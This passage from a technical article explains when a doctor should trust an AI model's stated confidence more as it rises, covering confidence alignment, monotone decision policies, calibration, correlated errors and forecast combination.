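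Corvelo Benz and colleagues analyzed both datasets again in 2026, using four levels of h. For a given h, the share of cases with Y = 1 rose approximately with b over most of its range in nearly all the groups and tasks, with the census task again the exception. Reversals that should make a person trust a model less as its confidence rises therefore seem uncommon in these data, though two datasets of simple tasks are weak evidence about doctors with years of experience and access to the patient.

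## Which property makes monotone trust optimal again?

Monotone policies fail when patients with higher confidences are less likely to benefit than patients with lower ones, and the decision threshold c lies between the two probabilities. A model is aligned with a doctor if no such reversals exist. If the model is aligned and both of the doctor's gains are positive, some monotone policy is the best of all policies that use h and b.

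### Perfect alignment

Corvelo Benz and colleagues define perfect alignment as follows:

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

If the doctor and the model are both at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, the first group must do at least as well. The condition doesn't restrict two groups when the doctor is more confident about one and the model is more confident about the other, and it doesn't restrict confidence pairs (h, b) that never occur.

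Here is an aligned example with 360 patients. Each entry gives the share who would benefit from treatment and the number of patients.

| | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High h | 0.4 (40 patients) | 0.7 (60) | 0.9 (60) |
| Low h | 0.1 (80 patients) | 0.3 (60) | 0.7 (60) |

The shares rise from left to right and from the bottom row to the top. The model is also calibrated. At b = 0.2, for example, 16 + 8 = 24 of 120 patients, or 20%, would benefit.

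There is a short proof that a monotone policy is best. Let p(h, b) = P(Y = 1 | h, b), and suppose the decision maker treats when p(h, b) ≥ c.

- The policy is optimal. With positive gains, treating is at least as good as not treating exactly when p ≥ c, so the policy makes the best decision at every pair.
- The policy is monotone. If it treats at (h, b), then p(h, b) ≥ c. At any pair with confidences at least as high, alignment makes the probability at least as high, so the policy treats there too.

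At a pair that never occurs, the policy can treat whenever it treats at some lower pair, which keeps it monotone.

In the example with c = 0.5, the doctor should treat hopeful cases when b is at least 0.5 and doubtful ones only when b = 0.8. She is then right for 276 of the 360 patients, or 76.7%, which is the best she can do using h and b. She would be right for 70% if she used only b and 67.8% if she used only h.

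A model can be aligned without being useful. One that reports the same b for everyone is perfectly aligned with any doctor whose own confidence is monotone, but it gives her no information.

### Is alignment necessary?

A doctor with one fixed threshold c needs only a weaker condition than alignment, because a reversal can harm her only if c lies between the two probabilities. In the earlier example with six pairs, every share was 0.3 or 0.7, so a doctor with c = 0.2 should treat everybody and one with c = 0.8 should treat nobody. Both policies are monotone, even though the model is badly misaligned.

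Alignment does become necessary if a monotone policy has to be best for every utility function with positive gains. As with b alone, if the probability drops from one pair to a higher one and both pairs occur, no monotone policy is best for a doctor whose threshold lies between the two probabilities.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez write that, under their earlier theory, alignment is necessary for a monotone expert to be optimal. This is right for a model whose users have many different thresholds, but it is too strong for a clinic that always makes the same decision with the same costs.

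By the same argument, a larger violation affects doctors across a wider range of thresholds. If the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.44 between two pairs, the fall matters only to doctors whose thresholds are between 0.44 and 0.50. Several small violations at different probability levels could still affect many doctors, each slightly.

### Trust in the model alone

Perfect alignment covers increases in both confidences. The rule that a doctor should never trust the model less because b is higher requires only a weaker property: for each fixed h, P(Y = 1 | h, b) never falls as b rises. In the table, the shares can't fall along any row but can be in any order down a column.

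Under this property, the best policy is a separate threshold on b for each level of human confidence. Corvelo Benz and colleagues state the result for perfect alignment, as their Theorem 2, but their proof compares only pairs with the same h. In terms of c, their threshold is

b*(h) = the highest b at which P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ c,

and the doctor should treat when b is above b*(h). If the probability is above c at every b, no such level exists and she should treat everyone at that h.

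In the table of 360 patients with c = 0.5, b*(high h) is 0.2 and b*(low h) is 0.5. If c drops to 0.35, she should treat all the patients she is hopeful about, since even at b = 0.2 their chance of benefiting is 0.4. For the patients she doubts, b*(h) is still 0.5.

Perfect alignment also requires that b*(h) never rise with h, so a more hopeful doctor never needs higher model confidence. Under the weaker property, the threshold can rise with h, as in the earlier example with patients at b = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, where the best policy was monotone in b but not in h.

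The thresholds also make the best policy easier to learn. A doctor with four levels of h, using a model that reports whole percentages from 1 to 100, faces 400 pairs of h and model confidence. The weaker property means she has to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of h, instead of the right decision for every pair.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure the difficulty by regret, the total expected utility that a learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Let |H| and |B| be the numbers of levels of h and b. They prove that for any way of learning, there is some population in which regret is at least of the order of

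√(|H|·|B|·T).

Under perfect alignment, a simple method keeps it to the order of

√(|H|·T·log T),

which doesn't depend on how finely the model reports its confidence. For each new patient, the method looks back at past patients with the same h, works out what each possible threshold would have earned on them, and uses the one with the highest average.

The method requires outcome data whatever the decision was. A doctor who starts an antibiotic before the laboratory has finished a culture can meet this requirement, because the culture later shows whether the infection was resistant. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave that case open.

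In tests on recorded decisions from the card game and the Human-AI Interactions dataset, the method had lower regret than one that learned each pair separately, except on the census task, even though the data weren't perfectly aligned. Two older algorithms that assume a rising probability did about as well as the method. Because the learners were algorithms, the result shows how much can be learned from the recorded confidences, but people may learn more slowly or differently.

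### Allowing small violations

Real data will rarely be perfectly aligned, so the 2023 paper by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez defines an approximate version. A model is α-aligned with a doctor if, after setting aside at most a share α/2 of the patients at each level of h, the remaining patients satisfy

P(Y = 1 | h, b) − P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) ≤ α whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

The allowance keeps a few unusual patients from determining α. It applies to kinds of patients, identified by the information available to the doctor and the model, so no one can improve α by removing the patients who had bad outcomes.

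Theorem 5 of the same paper limits what a monotone policy can lose. If the model is α-aligned, some monotone policy has an expected utility within

α·[u(1, 1) − u(0, 1) + 1.5·(u(0, 0) − u(1, 0))] = α·(g1 + 1.5·g0)

of the best policy. With α = 0 this is the perfect case again.

Constructing a monotone policy proves the limit. Suppose first that no patients are set aside. For each pair (h, b), let m be the highest probability at any pair whose confidences are no higher than h and b, respectively. Raising h or b only adds pairs to this set, so m never falls, and any policy that treats when m reaches a fixed level is monotone. Because violations are at most α, the pair's own probability p lies between m − α and m. The midpoint, m − α/2, is therefore within α/2 of p.

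A decision maker who treats when m − α/2 ≥ c can be wrong only if p is within α/2 of c. The loss from a wrong decision is (g0 + g1)·|p − c|, so it is at most (g0 + g1)·α/2 per patient.

If some patients are set aside, m can be calculated from the others. Even a completely wrong decision for a patient who was set aside adds a loss of at most the larger of g0 and g1, and at most a share α/2 of all patients are set aside. Adding the losses from the two groups gives a loss of at most α·(g0 + g1), which is slightly below the limit in the theorem.

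Corvelo Benz and colleagues restate the limit with u(0, 0) − u(0, 1) as the last term, which appears to be a misprint. It makes no difference when the utility is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, but the restated limit can be too small for other utilities. Suppose that not treating always has a utility of 0, and that treating has a utility of 1 for patients who benefit and −9 for those who don't, so c = 0.9. Half the patients have a lower h and a probability of benefit of 1, and the other half have a higher h, the same b and a probability of benefit of 0.8. The best policy treats only the first half and has an average utility of 0.5, while the best monotone policy has an average utility of 0. The difference is 0.5, but the restated limit would be 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

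### How much the limit tells us

In the example with six pairs, the largest violation is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the patients at each pair are alike, setting some of them aside doesn't reduce the violation, so α is 0.4. With both gains equal to 1, Theorem 5 limits the loss to 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, and the actual loss is 0.067.

A limit of 1.0 is uninformative here, because accuracy can't fall by more than 1. The policy constructed in the proof happens to be the best monotone policy in this example. Its one mistake, at high h and b = 0.5, lowers accuracy by 0.4 among the patients affected, which is the most the proof allows when no patients are set aside. But only a sixth of the patients are at that pair, so overall accuracy falls by 0.4/6, or about 0.067. The theorem also has to cover populations in which nearly everyone is at a pair with the worst possible error.

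Even for smaller violations, the limit in Theorem 5 may be weaker than one that follows without the theorem. Treating everyone and treating no one are both monotone policies, and when the two gains are 1, one of them is right for at least half the patients. The best monotone policy therefore loses at most 0.5 per patient compared with always being right, and Theorem 5 improves on this only if α is below 0.2. For the screening office with gains of 9 and 1, the better fixed decision loses at most 0.9 per patient by the same comparison, and the theorem improves on this only if α is below about 0.086.

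The theorem does show that a slight failure of alignment cannot make every monotone policy much worse than the best policy. As α goes to zero, so does the possible loss, whatever the population and however many confidence levels there are.

In the theorem, only the upper limit on the loss is proportional to the largest violation, although Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe the loss itself that way. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a less aligned model causes its users a larger loss. Two models with the same α can have very different losses, and the loss is zero if no reversal crosses c. In the earlier example with two pairs that each made up 1% of patients and had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, α could be as high as 0.1, which gives a limit of 0.25, but the loss was only 0.001.

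Anyone with enough data to estimate α can usually calculate the loss from using a monotone policy directly. For example, with four levels of h and a dozen of b, a computer can use the estimated probabilities to find the best monotone policy and compare it with the best policy overall.

### Measuring alignment

Two summary figures describe how far a model is from perfect alignment with a person. The maximum alignment error (MAE) is the largest violation:

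The MAE is the largest value of P(Y = 1 | h, b) − P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) over all pairs with h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

A model is always α-aligned with α equal to its MAE, without setting anyone aside, so Theorem 5 also holds with the MAE in place of α. (In machine learning, MAE more often stands for mean absolute error, which is unrelated.)

The expected alignment error (EAE) averages the sizes of the violations, counting each comparison in the right order as zero. In the example with six pairs, two of the 14 possible comparisons between different pairs are violations, each of 0.4, because the patients at high h and b = 0.5 do worse than two groups with lower or equal confidences. The average is 0.8/14 = 0.057. Corvelo Benz and colleagues instead divide the sum by the number of combinations of confidence levels, here 3 × 3 = 9, which gives 0.089. Published EAE figures are comparable only if they use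 the same divisor.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report both errors for the card game. The last column below adds Theorem 5's upper bound on the accuracy a monotone policy could lose, which is 2.5 times the MAE.

| Cards the player saw | EAE | MAE | Limit on the loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair sample | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 15 points |
| Biased away from the AI's confidence | 0.00065 | 0.10 | 25 points |
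| Biased toward the AI's confidence | 0.00693 | 0.20 | 50 points |

The limits differ by 35 points, but the accuracy of the best monotone policy barely differed between the groups. So in this game, alignment made little difference to what a perfectly informed monotone player could achieve. If alignment affected how well people did, it must have done so mostly through how they used the AI's confidence.

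The two errors can also give different impressions of the same data. From the first group to the last, the MAE roughly triples, while the EAE becomes 23 times as large. The last group had many more violations, but the MAE doesn't measure how many there are.

Neither error accounts for how many patients are at each pair or where the decision threshold is. The EAE, despite its name, gives a comparison between two rare pairs the same weight as one between two common pairs. To measure how much misalignment worsens its decisions, a clinic would need to weight violations by the number of patients and consider only those that cross its own threshold c.

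The MAE is also sensitive to chance. Suppose two pairs both have a true probability of 0.5, with 50 recorded patients at each. The difference between the observed shares has a standard deviation of 0.1, so chance alone could easily produce an apparent violation of 0.1. Because the MAE is the largest of many such differences, it tends to be too high in small samples.

### Alignment and calibration

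Alignment doesn't imply calibration, because it depends only on the order of the stated confidences. Suppose the stated confidences in the table of 360 patients were 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 instead of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The groups and their order would be the same, so alignment would be unaffected, but the stated confidence would now be 0.90 for a group in which 20% of patients benefit. Any relabeling that keeps distinct levels distinct and in the same order preserves alignment, but if it changes any of a calibrated model's numbers, the model is no longer calibrated.

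Calibration doesn't imply alignment either, as the example with six pairs showed. In the card game too, all three groups in the table had the same perfectly calibrated AI, and their alignment differed only because of the visible cards. In the two biased groups, the researchers gave one color four times the weight of the other when drawing the visible cards.

Alignment therefore depends on both the model and the person, so a model aligned with one doctor may be misaligned with a colleague who notices different things. A developer can check calibration from the model's predictions and the outcomes, but checking alignment also requires a record of what the person thought before seeing b. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that people may report their confidence inaccurately, which would distort the check.

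An aligned but uncalibrated model can mislead someone who sees only b. Suppose 60% of patients with a high h benefit from treatment at b = 0.4 and 70% at b = 0.6, while 20% and 30% of those with a low h do. The model is aligned with the doctor. Suppose also that 90 of the 100 patients at b = 0.4 have a high h and 90 of the 100 at b = 0.6 have a low h. Then 56% of all patients at b = 0.4 benefit, but only 34% of those at b = 0.6 do. With c = 0.5, a clerk who sees only b should treat at 0.4 and not at 0.6. The doctor, who also sees h, should follow a monotone policy of treating every patient with a high h and none with a low h.

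By the same arithmetic, alignment can depend on how finely one records h. The clerk is like a doctor whose confidence has only one level, and merging two levels into one created a reversal that neither had alone. The alignment errors in the card game were calculated with four levels of h, and they might be larger or smaller with ten.

A model has human-aligned calibration, the 2023 paper's term, if it has both properties, each within a tolerance α. If both hold perfectly, a monotone policy is best for both the clerk and the doctor, and the clerk can compare b directly with c. The doctor still can't treat b as the probability for her patient. In the table of 360 patients, where both properties hold perfectly, when the model reports 0.5, the probability is 0.7 for a patient she is hopeful about and 0.3 for one she doubts.

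## Which kinds of shared and private information produce alignment?

Whether an AI is aligned with a doctor depends on how her evidence about a patient relates to the AI's. Alignment is guaranteed if the AI has all of her evidence and makes full use of it, or if the two make unrelated errors. It can fail if they share errors. But in a standard model of shared errors, trust should fall as the AI's stated confidence b rises only if the AI is the weaker forecaster and its errors are strongly correlated with the doctor's.

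### The model has all of the doctor's evidence

Suppose the model receives every relevant fact that the doctor has, and b is the true probability of Y = 1 given all of these facts. Then

P(Y = 1 | h, b) = b.

Patients with the same h and the same b may have different records, but for each record the share who would benefit is b, so the share in the whole group is also b. This share rises with b and doesn't change with h, so it never falls when either confidence rises. The doctor's confidence may still vary between patients with identical records, for instance because she is tired, but alignment holds as long as that variation is unrelated to the outcome.

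Calibration alone would not be enough here. A model could be perfectly calibrated without using the doctor's notes it received, and her confidence would then carry information that b lacks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that if the doctor has other evidence, it is also not enough for b to be the true probability given the model's own inputs.

Alignment also holds in the reverse case, where the doctor has all the model's evidence. If h is the true probability given all her evidence, then P(Y = 1 | h, b) = h, and she can ignore the model. In both cases, one of the two predictions adds no information to the other, so there is little reason to combine them.

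### Independent evidence

Now suppose that h and b are independent given the outcome. Among patients who would benefit, a high h is then no more common where b is high than where it is low, and the same is true among patients who would not benefit. Across all patients h and b still tend to rise together, because both tend to be higher for those who would benefit. If both are calibrated, their odds multiply:

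odds of Y = 1 given h and b = odds(h) × odds(b) / prior odds.

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and the prior is the share of all patients who would benefit. By Bayes' rule, odds(h) equals the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the doctor's evidence, and odds(b) equals the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the model's. Multiplying odds(h) by odds(b) counts the prior twice, so we have to divide the product by the prior odds.

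With a prior of 0.5, h = 0.6 and b = 0.7, the odds are 1.5 × 2.33 / 1 = 3.5, or a probability of 0.78. This is higher than either confidence because each reflects evidence that the other does not.

Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, points out that many accounts of this rule leave out the division by the prior odds. The omission can be serious. If 80% of all patients benefit, the same h and b give a probability of only 0.47, because both are below the base rate and so reflect evidence against the treatment. Kahn's prior represents the background information everyone shares. So if the doctor and the model both used the same test, which alone gives a probability of 0.6, the right prior is 0.6. The combined probability is then 0.7, the same as b, because the doctor's 0.6 contained no information beyond the test.

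The product rises with both h and b, so alignment holds. The human confidence doesn't have to be calibrated. It is enough that P(Y = 1 | h) never falls as h rises, because then the likelihood ratio for h never falls either. The earlier impossibility theorem assumes a calibrated model and a human confidence that meets this condition, so adding independence given the outcome would remove all of its reversals.

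Exact independence is probably rare. A severe illness tends to make both the X-ray and the patient's complaints more striking. So even among patients who are ill, a model that reads the X-ray and a doctor who talks to the patient will tend to be confident about the same people.

### Affiliation

Affiliation is a weaker condition that allows for such links. Milgrom and Weber introduced it to auction theory in 1982 to describe bidders whose estimates of an object's value are related. Roughly, it means that high values of one variable tend to occur with high values of the others. To define it formally, let f(y, h, b) be the frequency of each combination of outcome y and confidences h and b. Any two combinations yield two new ones, one made of the higher value in each position and the other of the lower. The variables y, h and b are affiliated if the product of f for the two new combinations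 is always at least as large as the product of f for the original two.

To see why this guarantees alignment, take h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′, and start from the combinations (1, h, b) and (0, h′, b′). The higher values are (1, h′, b′) and the lower ones (0, h, b), so

f(1, h′, b′) × f(0, h, b) ≥ f(1, h, b) × f(0, h′, b′).

Dividing both sides by f(0, h, b) × f(0, h′, b′) gives

f(1, h′, b′) / f(0, h′, b′) ≥ f(1, h, b) / f(0, h, b).

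Each side of the inequality is the odds that Y = 1 at one pair of confidences, so the odds never fall when the confidences rise. For the outcome and a single signal, affiliation is the same as the monotone likelihood ratio property. The general inequality is called log-supermodularity, and Athey (1998), in *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, relates it to both affiliation and the monotone likelihood ratio property.

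In the severity example, Y, h and b are affiliated if the chance of benefit rises with severity, higher values of h and b are each relatively more likely at higher severity, and the doctor and the model err independently about how severe a case is. The doctor and the model can therefore respond to the same feature of a case without losing alignment, if that feature raises the chance of benefit.

Affiliation also still holds when someone groups h into coarser levels. Without affiliation, grouping can break alignment, as in the earlier example where a clerk who saw only b faced a reversal that the doctor didn't.

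But affiliation is stricter than alignment, because it also requires h and b to be positively related among patients with the same outcome. An example in *Contradictory Predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) shows that alignment doesn't need this. In a version with patients, 100 people have h = b = 0.5 and would all benefit. Another 100 have h = 0 and b = 0.5, and another 100 have h = 0.5 and b = 0, and none of these 200 would benefit. Both confidences are calibrated and the model is perfectly aligned, yet the correlation between h and b is −0.5.

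### Shared errors

Suppose the doctor and the AI each base their confidence on a numerical reading, such as a score for how suspicious an X-ray looks. Both readings average 0.5 for patients with Y = 1 and −0.5 for patients with Y = 0. The readings follow bell curves around these averages, with standard deviations σ_H for the doctor and σ_A for the AI, and their errors have correlation ρ. A higher reading always means higher confidence.

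If the doctor's reading is off by some amount, the AI's is off by k times that amount on average, where k = ρσ_A/σ_H. Given her reading x_H, the AI's reading should therefore be, on average,

k·x_H + (1 − k)·(average reading for the true outcome).

If k is below 1, this is higher for patients with Y = 1, so a higher AI reading is evidence for Y = 1. If k is above 1, the factor 1 − k is negative, and a higher AI reading is evidence for Y = 0. The combined log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) therefore rise with the AI's reading only if

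ρ < σ_H/σ_A.

With a prior of 0.5, the log-odds are w_A·x_A + w_H·x_H, where

w_A = (1 − ρσ_A/σ_H) / (σ_A²(1 − ρ²)) and w_H = (1 − ρσ_H/σ_A) / (σ_H²(1 − ρ²)).

For σ_A = 2, σ_H = 1 and ρ = 0.8, k is 1.6 and the weights are −0.42 on the AI and 1.67 on the human.

The weight is negative because, for a given reading by the doctor, the AI's reading is higher on average when the patient would not benefit. Suppose the doctor's reading is 1. If the patient would benefit, her reading is 0.5 too high, so the AI's is 0.8 too high on average, which puts it at 1.3. If the patient would not benefit, her reading is 1.5 too high, so the AI's is 2.4 too high on average, which puts it at 1.9. An AI reading of 1.9 or more therefore suggests that something has misled both of them, perhaps a shadow on the film that affects the AI more than her.

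At this reading the doctor's own confidence is h = 0.73. The table shows what happens as b rises:

| AI's reading | b | P(Y = 1 given h and b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

With a threshold of 0.7, she should treat at b = 0.60 but not at b = 0.67. If she multiplied the odds as though the errors were independent, she would get 0.85 in the last row instead of 0.62.

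Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the AI's weight can be negative only if σ_A is larger than σ_H. So in this model trust should fall as b rises only if the AI is the weaker forecaster and shares much of the doctor's error. If the AI is the better forecaster, with σ_A = 1 and σ_H = 2, the doctor's reading has the weight of −0.42 instead. Her trust should then rise with b, but she should require a higher b for patients she is more hopeful about. Alignment fails in either case, though the two weights can't both be negative.

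If the two forecasters are equally good, both get positive weight whenever the correlation between their errors, ρ, is below 1. Under a formula from Kahn, each calibrated forecaster's log-odds then get a weight of 1/(1 + ρ). With a prior of 0.5, h = 0.6 and b = 0.7 combine to 0.78 if the errors are uncorrelated and to 0.70 if ρ is 0.5, so correlation here weakens the evidence but doesn't change its direction.

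A monotone policy can't make use of a negative weight. If P(Y = 1) falls as b rises at a given h, the best it can do at that h is to treat everyone or no one, which means ignoring the AI. The table gives the resulting accuracy when σ_A = 2, σ_H = 1 and both kinds of error are equally bad:

| Error correlation ρ | Weight on the AI | Accuracy of the best policy | Accuracy of the best monotone policy |
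|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.8 | −0.42 | 71.2% | 69.1% |
| 0.95 | −2.31 | 81.0% | 69.1% |

The loss at ρ = 0.8 is only 2.1 points. It becomes large when the errors are nearly identical except in size, because the doctor could then use the AI's reading to cancel most of her own error.

Shared evidence doesn't necessarily produce errors like these. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models the evidence as cues with independent errors, and the human and the AI have some of these cues in common. If each side uses its own cues fully, k equals the fraction of the AI's cues that the human also has. This fraction can't exceed 1, so the AI's weight is never negative, and by the same reasoning neither is the human's. If the human has all of the AI's cues, the AI's weight is zero.

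The weight on the AI's reading can turn negative if the doctor uses the cues poorly. Suppose the errors of a second test have twice the standard deviation of the first's. The doctor simply averages the two results to get x_H, and the AI uses only the second result, x_A. The correct log-odds are the first result plus a quarter of the second, or 2·x_H − 0.75·x_A. For a given average, a higher AI reading means the more precise test gave a lower result, so the correct log-odds are lower.

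### Earlier work on combining forecasts

The condition on ρ is much older than AI assistance. In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out how to combine two unbiased forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's inflation, with weights that add up to 1. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, restate the result. The weight on the first forecast is

(σ_2² − ρσ_1σ_2) / (σ_1² + σ_2² − 2ρσ_1σ_2),

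which is negative if and only if ρ exceeds σ_2/σ_1. With the numbers used above, the weights are −0.33 and 1.33, in the same proportion as −0.42 and 1.67. In 1981 Winkler gave weights of this kind a Bayesian derivation, treating the forecasters' errors as jointly normal.

A negative weight puts the combined forecast outside the range of the two original forecasts. If the worse forecaster predicts inflation of 4% and the better one 3%, these weights give 2.67%. Radchenko and colleagues explain that highly correlated forecasts tend to miss on the same side, with the less reliable one further from the truth. The gap between them indicates how far to correct the better one.

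In practice forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. This would be a mistake if they knew the correlation, but they have to estimate it, and when the forecasts are similar, small errors in the estimate change the weights a lot. Suppose one forecaster's standard deviation is 1.1 times the other's. The weight on the slightly worse forecaster is 0.19 if the correlation is 0.85 and −0.38 if it is 0.95. Radchenko and colleagues found that setting negative weights to zero often improves the combined forecast because it makes the weights more stable, although zero was rarely the best cut-off in their simulations. In forecasts from a European Central Bank survey, allowing slightly negative weights could improve results by more than 10% over a cut-off of zero. For a doctor with few past cases, this suggests that a negative estimated weight on the AI may be only noise, and that she may do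 better by ignoring the AI than by acting on the estimate.

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) studied experts who start from the same prior, see different information, and each state the correct probability given what they have seen. Burdzy and Pal showed that, for any δ below 0.5, the probabilities of two such experts can differ by 1 − δ or more in at most a share 2δ/(1 + δ) of cases. For a difference of 0.9 or more, the limit is about 18% of cases. If a doctor and a model disagree that strongly more often, at least one of them is miscalibrated.

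However, a model can disagree strongly with the doctor and still be perfectly aligned. For example, a group of 1,100 patients can reach the limit of 18%. Of these, 900 have h = b = 0.1, and none of them would benefit. Another 100 have h = 0.1 and b = 1, the remaining 100 have h = 1 and b = 0.1, and all 200 would benefit. The model is perfectly aligned in this group, even though it and the doctor contradict each other on every patient who would benefit.

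### How strongly human and AI errors correlate

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues estimated how strongly the underlying confidence of people and image-recognition networks was correlated when they classified the same distorted photographs. After accounting for the correct label, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

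If these figures carried over to a decision with two outcomes, a correlation of 0.4 would give the AI a negative weight only if σ_H/σ_A were below 0.4. For a person who is right 90% of the time, the AI would have to be right less than 70% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, a human colleague would get a negative weight if he were right less than about 82% of the time. So a doctor has more reason to worry about shared errors when she asks a colleague than when she asks an AI of the same accuracy. These cut-offs are rough, because the photographs had 16 possible labels and the networks are now old.

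Language models and people also seem to find different questions hard. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, showed neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered results, and asked them to pick the real one. The models agreed more with each other than with the experts about which pairs were difficult. Adding an expert's judgment improved every team of models, even though the experts were slightly less accurate than the models. This is indirect evidence that the experts and models made different errors, but it doesn't give the correlation that the formula requires.

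Kong and colleagues estimated k from 2,199 answers to multiple-choice questions, which people gave before and after seeing an AI's response. It was 0.071 for GPT-4o and 0.127 for Llama-3.1-8b, two models from 2024. By subject, it was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The AI's weight turns negative only when k exceeds 1, so trust would fall as the AI's confidence rises only if the true k were at least five times these estimates. The estimates could be somewhat too low because they rely on people's stated confidence. The study also measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered a question correctly over repeated attempts, which may differ from any confidence it would show a user.

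A person and an AI probably make more similar errors when they examine the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists' assessments and the AI's were highly correlated even among cases with the same diagnosis. The diagnosis came from a panel of five specialists who saw the same X-rays, so any error the panel also made would not count as an error, and the true correlation may be higher.

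The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. In the model with two readings, a negative weight would therefore apply to the radiologist's own confidence in most cases, and her trust should still rise with b.

Agarwal and colleagues also identified cases in which the correct response to the AI's prediction was the opposite of what it would be if the errors were independent. This can happen even when neither forecast has a negative weight. For example, a doctor and a model might be equally good forecasters, with an error correlation of 0.5 and a prior of 0.5. If the doctor's confidence is 0.9 and the model's is 0.6, the correct probability is 0.85, so the model's report should lower her confidence. Multiplying the odds, as if the errors were independent, would raise it to 0.93. If the model's confidence were 0.8 instead, the correct probability would be 0.92. A report above the base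 rate can therefore be a reason for the doctor to lower her confidence, even though the correct probability always rises with the model's report.

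## Must a rational decision maker follow a monotone rule?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision maker rational only if her policy is monotone. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, she is rational if she makes the decision with the highest expected utility given what she knows. If a model isn't aligned with her, she can't always meet both standards. The better argument for monotone rules is practical, because they are easier to learn from experience.

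### Two meanings of "rational"

The 2023 paper relies on the counterfactual argument that a doctor who treats a patient at one pair of confidences would also have treated her at a higher pair. But in the causal model behind the argument, b has no effect on the outcome, so raising b while leaving the patient as she is wouldn't make the treatment more likely to help. A higher b can give the doctor a reason to treat only as evidence, by raising P(Y = 1 | h, b). In the earlier example with six pairs of confidences, this probability falls at high h when b rises from 0.433 to 0.5, so a doctor who knows this should treat only at the lower b. The argument sounds right because we assume that a higher number is better news, which is false in this example.

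A Bayesian, who updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility, bases her decision on P(Y = 1 | h, b). Rationality requires her to follow a monotone rule only if she also believes that this probability never falls as the confidences h and b rise, or at least never falls from above her decision threshold to below it. This belief is about both the model and herself, and it may be false. It is a sensible starting point for a doctor who knows nothing about a model except that its developers meant b to be a probability, and the counterfactual argument works for her.

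The 2023 paper also claims that its rational decision maker can never take optimal decisions in certain populations, which is true because the paper uses "rational" to mean monotone. It separately claims that she is "unlikely to discover" the best policy, but this is a claim about learning and could be true of a Bayesian too. By 2026, Corvelo Benz and colleagues put "rational" in brackets when they described an expert who follows a monotone rule, and they defined the optimal policy by expected utility alone.

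Guo and colleagues use "rational" in the Bayesian sense. Their rational decision maker sees the features of the case, a human recommendation and an AI recommendation, knows how all of these relate to the outcome, and adopts the recommendation with the higher expected payoff. Her average payoff is the rational benchmark, an upper limit on what people in the same experiment can achieve. The rational baseline is the average payoff she would get by always following the human or always following the AI, whichever is higher.

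We can apply these measures to the example with six pairs, taking h and b as the only evidence. Suppose that the doctor alone treats at middle and high h, and that the model recommends treatment only at b = 0.7. The baseline is then 56.7% and the benchmark is 70%, so the best monotone policy, at 63.3%, gets half of the possible gain. The doctor and the model disagree about 400 patients. The Bayesian follows the model for 200 of them, so the appropriate reliance level is 50%. The best monotone policy follows the model for only 100, a reliance level of 25%, so a doctor using that policy under-relies on the AI.

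However, the benchmark assumes that the decision maker fully knows how the recommendations and outcomes are related. Someone who does worse than the benchmark may still have made good use of the little she knew.

### What philosophers require of trust in an expert

Philosophers discuss a similar question under the name of deference. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) starts from a definition adapted from Gaifman (1988). You treat a forecaster as an expert about the weather if, given that her probability of rain is x, yours is also x. For a classifier with stated confidence b, this means that the user's own beliefs satisfy P(Y = 1 | b) = b. A user who treats the model as an expert in this sense believes it is calibrated, so her trust rises with b.

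Elga points out that this kind of deference is right only if the forecaster has all your information and reasons well from it. Suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know, gives rain a 5% chance. He should then adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru:

P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X),

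where H is any claim and X is the information that you have and she lacks.

Treating someone as a guru doesn't require trusting her more as her stated confidence rises. Suppose the forecaster says 5% on days with thick but stable cloud and 10% on days with thin cloud. Suppose also that seeding raises the chance of rain to 60% when the cloud is thick and does nothing when it is thin. Someone who has seeded the clouds should then expect rain after a forecast of 5% but not after one of 10%. The same can happen when a doctor has private information. In the example with six pairs, a model that learned the doctor was very hopeful would change its prediction of 0.433 to 0.7 and its prediction of 0.5 to 0.3.

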